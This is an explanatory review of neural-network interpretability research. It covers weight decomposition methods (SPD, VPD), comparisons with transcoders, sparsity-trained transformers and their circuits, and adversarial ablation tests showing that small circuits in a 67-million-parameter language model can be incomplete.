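| 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | one component per function, some mixed | one input subcomponent per function, one block for the output weights |
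| 100 functions, 50 neurons in two layers | similar, with more mixing | similar to one layer |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons in three layers | struggled | similar to one layer |

The second row tests whether SPD finds mechanisms that don't exist. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the copying matrix but used only two, the correct number for a plane. The results for two and three layers varied with the random seed.

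APD and SPD split the output weights of the 50-neuron network differently. APD found about 100 components, roughly one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were always active together, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey interpret as a single block that carries all the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. They concluded that APD's answer was wrong, probably because of a poor choice for the number of active components, but admitted that they had originally been unsure which answer to expect. The test is weaker evidence because they decided which answer was right after seeing the results, and because Bhagat and colleagues traced this network's apparent computation in superposition to unintended mixing.

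SPD is less sensitive to its settings than APD, but its results still depend on them. When the penalty on importance was too small, several subcomponents became active for the same function. When it was too large, SPD broke up the output block and reproduced the network's output less accurately. On toy networks, researchers can see which setting gives the expected answer, but on a language model they have no expected answer to compare against.

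### Looking for the worst removal

Random masks can miss damaging combinations. Suppose a network has 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents, half of which add 0.1 to the output while the other half subtract 0.1, so that together they cancel. With random masks, the cancellation is imperfect and the output typically changes by about 0.3. If we keep all the subcomponents that add and remove all those that subtract, the output changes by 5.

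VPD looks for such cases during training. It starts with masks that obey the same limits as in SPD and repeatedly changes them in the direction that damages the output most. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances so that even these masks, which Bushnaq and colleagues call adversarial, do little damage.

For each weight matrix W, VPD writes

W = Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. This makes the sum exact. The masked version is

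W′ = Σ mᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ + m₀Δ

where each mask mᵢ lies between gᵢ and 1, and m₀ can be anything from 0 to 1. The remainder therefore counts as unneeded on every input.

The importance g now depends on the token position as well as the text. A transformer predicts it from the model's activations in all layers, since whether the output needs a subcomponent can depend on what happens later. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

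L = β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₃ + β₄L₄ + β₅L₅

| Term | What it penalises | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| L₁, adversarial reconstruction | change in the output under adversarial masks | any combination removable |
| L₂, stochastic reconstruction | change in the output under random masks | any combination removable |
| L₃, importance minimality | Σ gᵖ, averaged over token positions | few needed |
| L₄, frequency minimality | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + N), averaged over token positions | simple |
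| L₅, remainder | the squared size of Δ | sum to the weights |

In L₁ and L₂, the change is the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs. The researcher chooses the positive exponent p. N is the sum of gᵖ for the same subcomponent over the whole batch, so it is roughly the number of positions that need the subcomponent.

L₄ is new in VPD. It is there because a rank-one matrix can combine two mechanisms. If two mechanisms read along V₁ and V₂ but write along the same direction U, then

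UV₁ᵀ + UV₂ᵀ = U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ

which is again a rank-one matrix. Suppose each mechanism is needed at 100 positions, with no overlap. The importances add up to 200 whether the mechanisms share a subcomponent or not, so L₃ gives no reason to separate them. Before averaging, L₄ is 200 · log₂(201), or about 1,530, for the shared subcomponent, but only 200 · log₂(101), or about 1,330, for two separate ones. This gives training a reason to split the mechanisms.

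Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such sharing in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its activation was positive or negative. They are not confident that L₄ is the best remedy, and they know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers and left out the token embeddings, which the model also uses to produce its output. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available. It used 9,972 of them, and the average token position needed 205, or about 2% of those in use:

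| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

VPD can find more mechanisms in a matrix than the matrix has dimensions, but these totals don't show that it did so here. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so singular value decomposition could split them into up to 18,432 pieces in total, nearly twice as many as VPD used. Individual matrices may still have more subcomponents than dimensions, but the four in the second layer's attention have only 15, 48, 226 and 97 in use.

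To see how much of the model's ability the subcomponents preserve, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. They left out the remainder Δ in every version except the original model:

| Version | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
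| All subcomponents intact | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 means that the right token gets a probability of about 6.7% on a geometric average, and 3.02 means about 4.9%. The decline looks modest in these terms but severe in the last column, which gives the share of the original training after which the full model had the same loss. A model's loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. This one had reached 3.02 after 8% of its training, and the other 92% lowered the loss by only 0.31. Near the end, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to nearly a fifth of the training.

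We can learn little about small circuits from the 82.4% figure because that version keeps every subcomponent. The versions that keep only the needed subcomponents are the relevant test, and they predict text about as well as the model did a tenth of the way through training.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which also recovered about 10% but replaced only one layer. VPD's result is good by that standard, since it covers all the layers at once. But GPT-4 is a very different model, and the comparison holds only if both models were trained with similar compute efficiency.

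### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained two kinds of transcoder on the same model, one for separate layers and one that wrote to several layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active units. It rose less with VPD than with either kind of transcoder.

Counting units fairly is difficult because transcoder features and VPD subcomponents differ in size. A feature in a single-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so it has 768 + 768 = 1,536 weights. A VPD subcomponent connects the stream with the layer's 3,072 neurons, so it has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 weights, and each of the MLP layer's two matrices needs its own subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also compared the number of active units needed to reconstruct each MLP output and the total number of active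 weights. VPD also did better on both measures.

VPD's lead depends on the training objective. The comparison scored the model's final output, which VPD is trained to preserve, whereas transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer did consistently better. They argue that it still has an advantage because its performance suffered less than that of transcoders when the training and test objectives differed. So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that weight components describe a model more accurately than the same number of learned features.

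By one test, VPD's subcomponents are about as easy to interpret as features from transcoders with the usual training, and easier than features from transcoders trained on the final output. In the test, a language model has to pick out the one text that doesn't activate a unit from among several that do. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. These results ignore importances below 0.1, and VPD scored much lower without that cutoff. The cutoff seems reasonable, since it raises the cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95.

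VPD has a clearer advantage in avoiding the feature splitting that larger dictionaries cause. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, from about 19,000 to 156,000. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their features, both with about 4,000 and with about 32,000.

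The third demand explains the difference. Narrow versions of one mechanism have overlapping directions, like the three pieces of the copying matrix, so leaving in the supposedly unneeded versions distorts the output. The size of a circuit therefore depends less on how many units the researcher makes available. However, a constant number of subcomponents does not by itself prove that every run found the same ones.

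### Attention across several heads

Earlier circuit searches often treat an attention head as one unit, so they can miss a computation that several heads share. In VPD, a subcomponent of the model's query or key matrix can have weights in several heads, because each of these matrices contains the weights of all six heads in a layer side by side.

In each head, the query at one token and the key at another determine how strongly the first token attends to the second. Before the final normalisation, the attention score between positions s and t is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

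score = Σ (Vᵢ · xₛ)(Uᵢ · RUⱼ)(Vⱼ · xₜ)

Here i runs over the query subcomponents and j over the key subcomponents. The vectors xₛ and xₜ are the activations at the two positions, and the matrix R depends on the distance between the positions. The outer factors measure how strongly each token activates its subcomponent, and the middle factor measures how well the two subcomponents match in that head at that distance.

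In the second layer, the 15 query and 48 key subcomponents form 720 pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous token. Its query subcomponent is needed at 96.7% of positions and its key subcomponent at 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on attention to recent tokens.

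This experiment is stronger evidence than the weights alone, because most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head, but small weights could have no useful effect. The researchers also asked why the model would use several heads to look at the same tokens. The heads seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, although the measured differences from chance were small.

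The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which is needed at 16% of positions. This pair directs attention to the most recent of these boundaries, at different distances in different heads. One attention head therefore takes part in both behaviours, and a circuit made of whole heads could not separate them.

A third example depends more on context. One query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but usually counts as needed only after words such as "it" and "there", as in "it seems" or "there is". This is because it interacts with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" and more weakly to "here" and "it". Attention rises only when the verb and one of these words are both present. The detector is crude enough that a verb can attend to an unrelated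 "it" in an earlier sentence.

In this example, looking only at the query subcomponent's activation would have been misleading. It is also strongly active on "she is", but has little effect on attention there because there is no matching key. Causal importance avoids this problem because it measures the effect on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits of subcomponents through the whole model for a few prompts.

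### Changing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent performs one computation, changing it should alter the corresponding behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Always predicting "o" after a colon would not work, because colons have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one, kept its reading direction V, and replaced its writing direction U with one that raises the score of "o". This edit required no training.

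For comparison, they trained the same matrix with LoRA, a common technique that learns a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. Its examples taught it to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon and to leave other predictions alone. They then compared how much each method disturbed the model's other predictions for a given probability of "o":

| Training examples for LoRA | Within 20 tokens of an emoticon | In the rest of the data |
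|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA better | manual edit better |
| 947 | LoRA better | LoRA better |

Training on enough examples therefore worked better than editing by hand. Manual editing could still be useful when suitable examples are hard to find, or when researchers want to know what a change will do before they make it. Emoticons were a favourable case for manual editing, as Bushnaq and colleagues chose them because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. However, they used the first editing method they tried, and the changed signal still had to pass through another layer, which may have caused some of the side effects.

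### Where the decomposition stops

The language model in these experiments is tiny by current standards, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. Even in this model, VPD left out the token embeddings, which make up about 39 million of the 67 million parameters and could hold information about words that a circuit needs.

Researchers using VPD also have to choose the five weights in the loss, the exponent p, and the number and size of the adversary's steps. SPD's results on toy networks show that a poor choice of even one penalty can change the decomposition. With enough steps, VPD's adversary can still ruin the output by removing subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded. But requiring complete protection against the adversary could rule out a good decomposition, because unused mechanisms cause slight interference and an adversary can add up many small contributions.

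A more basic problem is that the method cannot separate mechanisms that are always active together. It relies on inputs that need one mechanism but not the other, and without such inputs the loss does not determine where to divide the two. For the copying matrix, for example, any two perpendicular directions in the plane give two pieces that add up to the same matrix. For the same reason, the 50 subcomponents of the output block in SPD's test had no particular meaning individually. Such a block is also part of every circuit, however small the rest of the circuit is.

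Each subcomponent covers only a single rank of a single matrix, so a mechanism often needs several, and researchers have to group them. In the toy networks, they could do this by inspection. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an automatic method for VPD, but it groups only subcomponents that tend to be needed at the same token position. It would miss the connection between a query at one token and a key at another, which an attention mechanism may use. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their own analysis, since single subcomponents were usually clear enough.

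Finally, VPD divides the weight matrices but not the neurons between them. A neuron may become active only when two subcomponents both send it input, as in the earlier AND examples. VPD can list both subcomponents as necessary, but the list doesn't include the rule that combines them. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study these interactions. They suspect that the third demand keeps many of them simple, because a subcomponent that interacts with many others would be hard to remove without affecting the output.

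## Training networks to have small circuits

The methods described so far look for better units inside a trained network. Researchers can also change the network itself so that its neurons develop clearer meanings during training. They could then build circuits directly from neurons and weights, without a dictionary or decomposition that might misrepresent the computation.

### Making neurons compete

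An early attempt changed the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with much bigger shares for bigger numbers. SoLU then multiplies each neuron's input by its share. With four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread over several neurons loses most of it.

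Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by adding a layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size. In SoLU models with up to 40 layers, people who didn't know which model a neuron came from could find a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. With 64 layers, the gain was smaller, from 33% to 42%.

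The normalisation can also bring back the features that SoLU suppresses. When no strong feature is present, it scales the small activations up again, so later layers can use features that barely show in the activations researchers inspect. In an informal check of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the normalisation than before it. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure. It covers only a neuron's strongest activations, and a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and others when weakly active.

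### Keeping most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also limited activations to about one non-zero value in four.

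Limiting the number of non-zero weights discourages superposition because spreading a feature out takes more of them. A neuron needs one non-zero weight to read a feature from a single channel (one dimension of the residual stream), but 25 if the model spreads the feature over 25 channels. The limit also gives the residual stream meaningful axes, since rotating the stream would make most of the zeros in the surrounding weights non-zero.

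Sparse models can be made much wider without adding non-zero weights. For example, a million non-zero weights fill a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, giving each neuron 1,000 connections. If we spread the same weights over a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, there are ten times as many neurons, with only 100 connections each.

### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes.

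To find a circuit, they learned a mask that keeps or removes each node, with a penalty on the number kept. They fixed each removed node at its average activation over the pretraining data. Using values from a paired input instead would have hidden some nodes, such as those that copy a variable's name when both inputs use the same name. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

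At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model (one without the limit on weights). Removing only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely reduced its performance on the task.

Some of the sixteenfold difference may come from counting edges after pruning nodes. If ten neurons and ten channels remain in a dense model, all 100 weights between them count, even if most do nothing useful. If each neuron in a sparse model takes input from only two of the channels, only 20 weights count. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes and still found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits on three English-language tasks. The advantage was clear for two tasks about pronouns, but for predicting question marks, only two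 of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. Drori also doubts that the pruned circuits always work as the full model does.

Gao and colleagues also examined how size, sparsity and training affect the results:

| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-zero weights in a model of the same size | worse | smaller |
| A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights | better | smaller |
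| More training data | better | usually larger |

Widening the model looks like the best option, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a challenge.

### Closing a string, unit by unit

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training data, an opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it form one token, either (" or ('. The circuit works as follows:

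1. The embeddings of the two tokens write to different channels of the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read those channels. One, the quote detector, is positive for both tokens. The other, the quote classifier, is positive for (" and negative for ('.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote classifier as its value, which is what the head copies. The last token's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote.
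4. The head writes the copied value at the last token. A positive value favours a double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. After the softmax, the opening quote receives about 98% of the attention. If the classifier is +1 or −1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, the head writes about +0.98 or −0.98, which is easily enough to tell the two cases apart.

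Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value throughout the pretraining data. This raised the loss about 18% as much as setting the query to zero did, so the claim is approximately correct.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. So even here, the units are not dedicated to one task. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the pretraining data, but others don't. Still, a person can inspect 41 connections, whereas a neuron in an ordinary model can have thousands.

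### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A value channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages its activations over all the tokens so far. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head promotes the double bracket if the average exceeds a threshold.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets, because two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average (0.1) as one among ten, and no threshold can separate the two cases. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with two. Both predictions held for the full model, which is stronger evidence for the circuit than its ability to reproduce the model's usual answers.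 Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

This circuit took more manual work than the first. The researchers merged some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels in their explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the model. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. They doubted that anyone could easily trace such a circuit without examples of the task.

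Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand, and they had chosen those three tasks because their circuits looked simple. In more complex tasks, the model still spreads some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may always be useful to a model, or that making models much wider might remove it.

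### Meanings beyond a single task

Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, looked for neurons associated with 106 Python concepts in a sparse model that OpenAI released. The concepts were 43 syntactic constructs, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in names, such as print and list. Wilam generated 50 pieces of code for each pair of a construct and a name, and recorded the output of every MLP layer at the last token. A "neuron" in this study is one dimension of that output, not one of the neurons inside the layer. The paper reports 1,276 pairs, but 43 × 63 is 2,709, so it is unclear which pairs the study covered.

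For each construct, Wilam kept only the neurons that were consistently active with every built-in name, and for each name, only those consistently active with every construct. Each of the 106 concepts had some neurons left under nine combinations of settings. This is weak evidence of dedicated circuits, since a neuron active on almost any Python code would meet these criteria for every concept.

A control gives more information. Wilam wrote code that contained a keyword without its construct, such as "break" in a comment or a variable called breakdown_count, and set aside the neurons that were also active there. In layer 5, with the highest activation threshold and the strictest consistency requirement, the totals were:

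| Concepts | Neurons kept | Not active for the keyword alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 simple statements, such as import and break | 16 | 10 |
| 18 other constructs with keywords, such as loops | 55 | 32 |
| 34 built-in names | 36 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 62.5% is therefore 10 out of 16 neurons, across six constructs. At the lowest activation threshold, with the same consistency requirement, the share averaged 8.3% for constructs and 2.4% for built-in names. The share for names is low partly because the method removes any neuron that responds to a name only in certain constructs.

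The six simple statements had similar sets of neurons in layer 3, although some do very different things, such as importing a module and leaving a loop. Wilam concludes that the model groups constructs by their structure more than by their meaning. But Wilam did not ablate any neurons, so the neurons in these sets may have no effect on the output. The study also did not test whether any set was sufficient for a computation, so the sets only list candidate neurons for a circuit search.

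Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, intervened on one weight at a time. They set a weight in an MLP layer to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". They then tested the rule in two ways. Removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied had to preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect, and removing it only where the rule applied had to preserve at most 25%. A good rule also could apply to no more than half of all tokens.

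The percentages of non-zero weights that passed were:

| Model | Tested on the text used to write the rule | Confirmed on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models failed on the new samples, but a substantial number in the sparse models remained. Most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no confirmed short rule. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so they miss weights with more abstract roles, and they describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The most useful result for finding circuits may be a neuron that responds to numbers. Its nine input weights have separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, so a circuit made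 of weights can be more specific than one made of neurons.

### Cost, and what sparse models say about dense ones

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the units that do this handle about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. These units work inefficiently when the non-zero weights are scattered. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to become as efficient as dense ones.

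If nobody will use sparse models for practical work, their circuits are useful mainly for understanding dense models. But a dense model can use the same neurons for several features, which sparse training discourages, so it may compute the same answer differently. A small circuit in a sparse model would then be a poor guide to how the dense model works.

Gao and colleagues reply that both kinds of model may learn many of the same patterns of computation. They propose training sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3 and cataloguing the patterns in their circuits, so that researchers know what to look for in larger dense models. Their preliminary evidence is that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting largely the same tokens, with a correlation about as strong as the one between two dense models trained from different random seeds. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict,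 so this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The bracket trick is more specific evidence, though a dense model could also fail on long lists for other reasons.

Their other proposal is to connect a sparse model to the dense model of interest. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with bridges to an existing four-layer dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates activations between the two models in both directions. During training, they also ran hybrids that start in one model and continue in the other, and optimized the hybrids' outputs to match the dense model's. The eight attention and MLP layers can be divided between the two models in 256 ways, so they used only the hybrids that switch once.

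They then found a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. On code with a double quote, they changed the channel to its value for a single quote and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, as "while True" does and "return True" does not. The dense model's answer shifted in the expected direction, but less steeply.

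These tests support the claim that a channel in the sparse model can identify a meaningful direction in the dense one, but they do not establish that the two models share a circuit, because the bridges were trained to translate activations and the dense model might compute or use the quote type through different steps. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests, which would take less work than explaining a whole model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) cautions that the early results do not guarantee success with more capable systems. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) proposes using post-training to concentrate the circuit for a chosen behaviour, as another alternative to training a sparse model from scratch.

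## Testing whether a small circuit is the real one

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking that the output stays the same. A circuit that passes can produce the output by itself, but the removed parts may still have important effects on the output in the full network, because those effects can cancel out when researchers remove all the parts together.

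Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and a circuit gives the right one a lead of 2 in the logits. Two units outside the circuit also affect the lead, one by +3 and the other by −3:

| Outside units kept | Lead | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Both (the full model) | 2 | 88% |
| Neither | 2 | 88% |
| Only the +3 unit | 5 | 99% |
| Only the −3 unit | −1 | 27% |

Suppose the correct token leads the wrong one by 2, and two units outside the circuit contribute +3 and −3 to that lead. The usual test compares the full model with the model after both units are removed. The lead is 2 in each case, so both units seem unneeded. But removing only the −3 unit raises the lead to 5, and removing only the +3 unit lowers it to −1, which makes the model choose the wrong token.

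### Searching for the most damaging removal

Adversarial ablation keeps the circuit intact and looks for the combination of removals outside it that damages the output most. Give each outside unit i a mask mᵢ, from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact), and let D(m) be the difference between the full model's output and the masked model's, measured for example by the KL divergence. The usual test measures D with every mask at 0. Adversarial ablation looks for

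max D(m), over all masks from 0 to 1

In the example, the wrong answer appears when we keep the −3 unit and remove the +3 unit.

A network has too many combinations of outside units to try them all, so a program adjusts the masks step by step to increase the damage. Finding a damaging removal shows that some of the outside units matter, but if the program finds none, a longer search might still succeed. A formal proof would settle whether a damaging removal exists, but nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large language model.

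Wang and colleagues' completeness test is different because it removes units from inside the circuit.

The result of adversarial ablation also depends on how researchers divide the network. If the +3 and −3 units are two halves of one mechanism and we treat them as a single unit, we can only remove them together, and the output doesn't change. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem in VPD, their method for splitting weights into subcomponents. VPD tests the subcomponents before grouping them, so it may be stricter than necessary. They don't know whether this matters much in practice.

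### Six subcomponents for "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues tried both kinds of test on their four-layer language model. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents responsible, they kept the subcomponents fixed and learned a new importance for each one at each token, rewarding a high probability for "her" and penalising the total importance.

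One search simply scaled each subcomponent by its importance, and it kept six subcomponents. The other also had to preserve "her" under random and adversarial removals, and it kept 150. The probabilities of "her" were:

| Circuit | Everything else removed | Random removals | Adversarial removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

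By the usual test, the six subcomponents look like an excellent circuit. They also make a plausible story, with two pathways:

1. Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". Two more in the fourth attention layer carry the information that she is female to the next token, "lost".
2. Two subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun after it.

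Removing the first pathway's last subcomponent from the full model changes the most likely next word from "her" to "his", which supports the pathway. The six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost", a prompt that the search didn't use.

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but their failure under adversarial removal shows that they don't explain why the full model prefers "her" to the alternatives. The full model also contains pathways that favour other words, and parts that suppress those pathways. Removing everything outside the circuit removes both, so "her" has little competition. An adversary can keep the pathways and remove the parts that suppress them, much like keeping the −3 unit without the +3 unit.

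Even in the plain test, both circuits give "her" a higher probability than the model they are supposed to explain. The probability is 0.586 in the full model, 0.895 in the small circuit and 1.000 in the larger one. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" and did not require either circuit to match the model's uncertainty.

The difference between 6 and 150 also exaggerates the effect of adversarial testing. According to the notes Bushnaq and colleagues published with the paper, the penalty on importance had a weight of 1 in the search that found six subcomponents and 0.09 in the search that found 150. The total weight on predicting "her" was the same in both, so the first search had about 11 times as much pressure to find a small circuit. Nobody knows how many subcomponents it would have kept under the lighter penalty. A third search, which used random removals but no adversary, kept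 14 subcomponents. Its circuit also gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 under adversarial removal, so random removals were a poor substitute for adversarial ones.

Even the 150 subcomponents don't fully explain the prediction, because an adversary can still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. The test also favoured this circuit, since the search had trained it against the same kind of attack with the same four adjustment steps. An attack with more steps might lower the probability further.

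The researchers repeated the experiment with "The prince lost his crown", where the full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The larger circuit had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess circuit at the same token positions. The smaller circuit again had six subcomponents and failed under adversarial removal.

Small circuits can still suggest useful hypotheses. The prince's pathway for gender uses subcomponents that are active for both men and women, though more often for men. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may predict a male pronoun unless something indicates a woman. The change from "her" to "his" in the full model also fits this hypothesis. But one of the subcomponents in the princess's pathway is also active in unrelated contexts, perhaps especially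 scientific ones, so not every part of the small circuit specialises in gender.

### Closing an angle bracket

In the second example, the prompt is "< u , v" and the model should close the bracket. It gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The search without an adversary found 14 subcomponents that predict ">" correctly when everything else is removed but fail completely under adversarial removal. The search with an adversary found 158.

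Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the second attention layer's output subcomponents at the token "v". They did this in the full model and in the circuit of 158, with these results:

| Where they removed the subcomponents | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.015 |
| Circuit, with everything outside it removed | about 1.000 |
| Circuit, with adversarial removals outside it | 0.021 |

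Removing these subcomponents from the full model lowers its probability from 0.547 to 0.015, but removing them seems to have no effect when everything outside the circuit is also removed. This mismatch is a clear failure of completeness. Adversarial removal gives almost the same answer as the full model.

I find this more convincing than the princess example because the first row of the table involves no adversary. A sceptic could say that the adversary in the princess example creates strange conditions that never occur in practice.

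Removing parts of the full model also helps show what each one contributes. Without the third attention layer's output at "v", the probability of ">" falls to 0.02, while the probability of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of a closing square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still assigns probability to closing brackets, but no longer matches them to the kind that was open. In the fourth attention layer, removing all but one of the circuit's output subcomponents lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one ruins the prediction. The researchers think it sets the usual size of the activations, so a subcomponent can be necessary without carrying any information about brackets.

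Two of the circuit's attention layers use subcomponents that are active at almost every token, and nothing in the circuit seemed to require a comma first. The researchers therefore tested whether the model would also predict a closing bracket immediately after "u". The most likely next token there was ">", but its probability was lower, at 0.119. The model did not predict ">" after the comma, where the expression is clearly unfinished.

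### Does most circuit research have this problem?

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem is likely to arise whenever researchers select parts of a network with masks but without an adversary. They say this covers a large fraction of the research on finding subnetworks. If they are right, many published circuits leave out parts the network uses.

Their own evidence is much narrower: small circuits for three prompts in one model with 67 million parameters. They argue that circuits from earlier mask-based methods are very unlikely to withstand adversarial removal, but they don't report testing any of those circuits this way.

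Many of those searches also differ from theirs in ways that could make the problem less severe:

- **They match the whole output.** ACDC and Edge Pruning compare the circuit's probabilities with the model's. The KL divergence between a model that gives "her" 0.586 and one that gives it 0.895 is at least 0.32, so these methods would have had a reason to keep some of the parts that favour or suppress other words.
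- **They use many prompts.** Two effects may cancel by chance on one prompt, but they are less likely to cancel on a thousand. If one part always suppresses another, though, more prompts won't help.
- **They replace activations instead of removing weights.** If a rival pathway and the part that suppresses it have the same values on the clean and corrupted inputs, replacing either has no effect. They don't disrupt the test, but the search will leave both out of the circuit.

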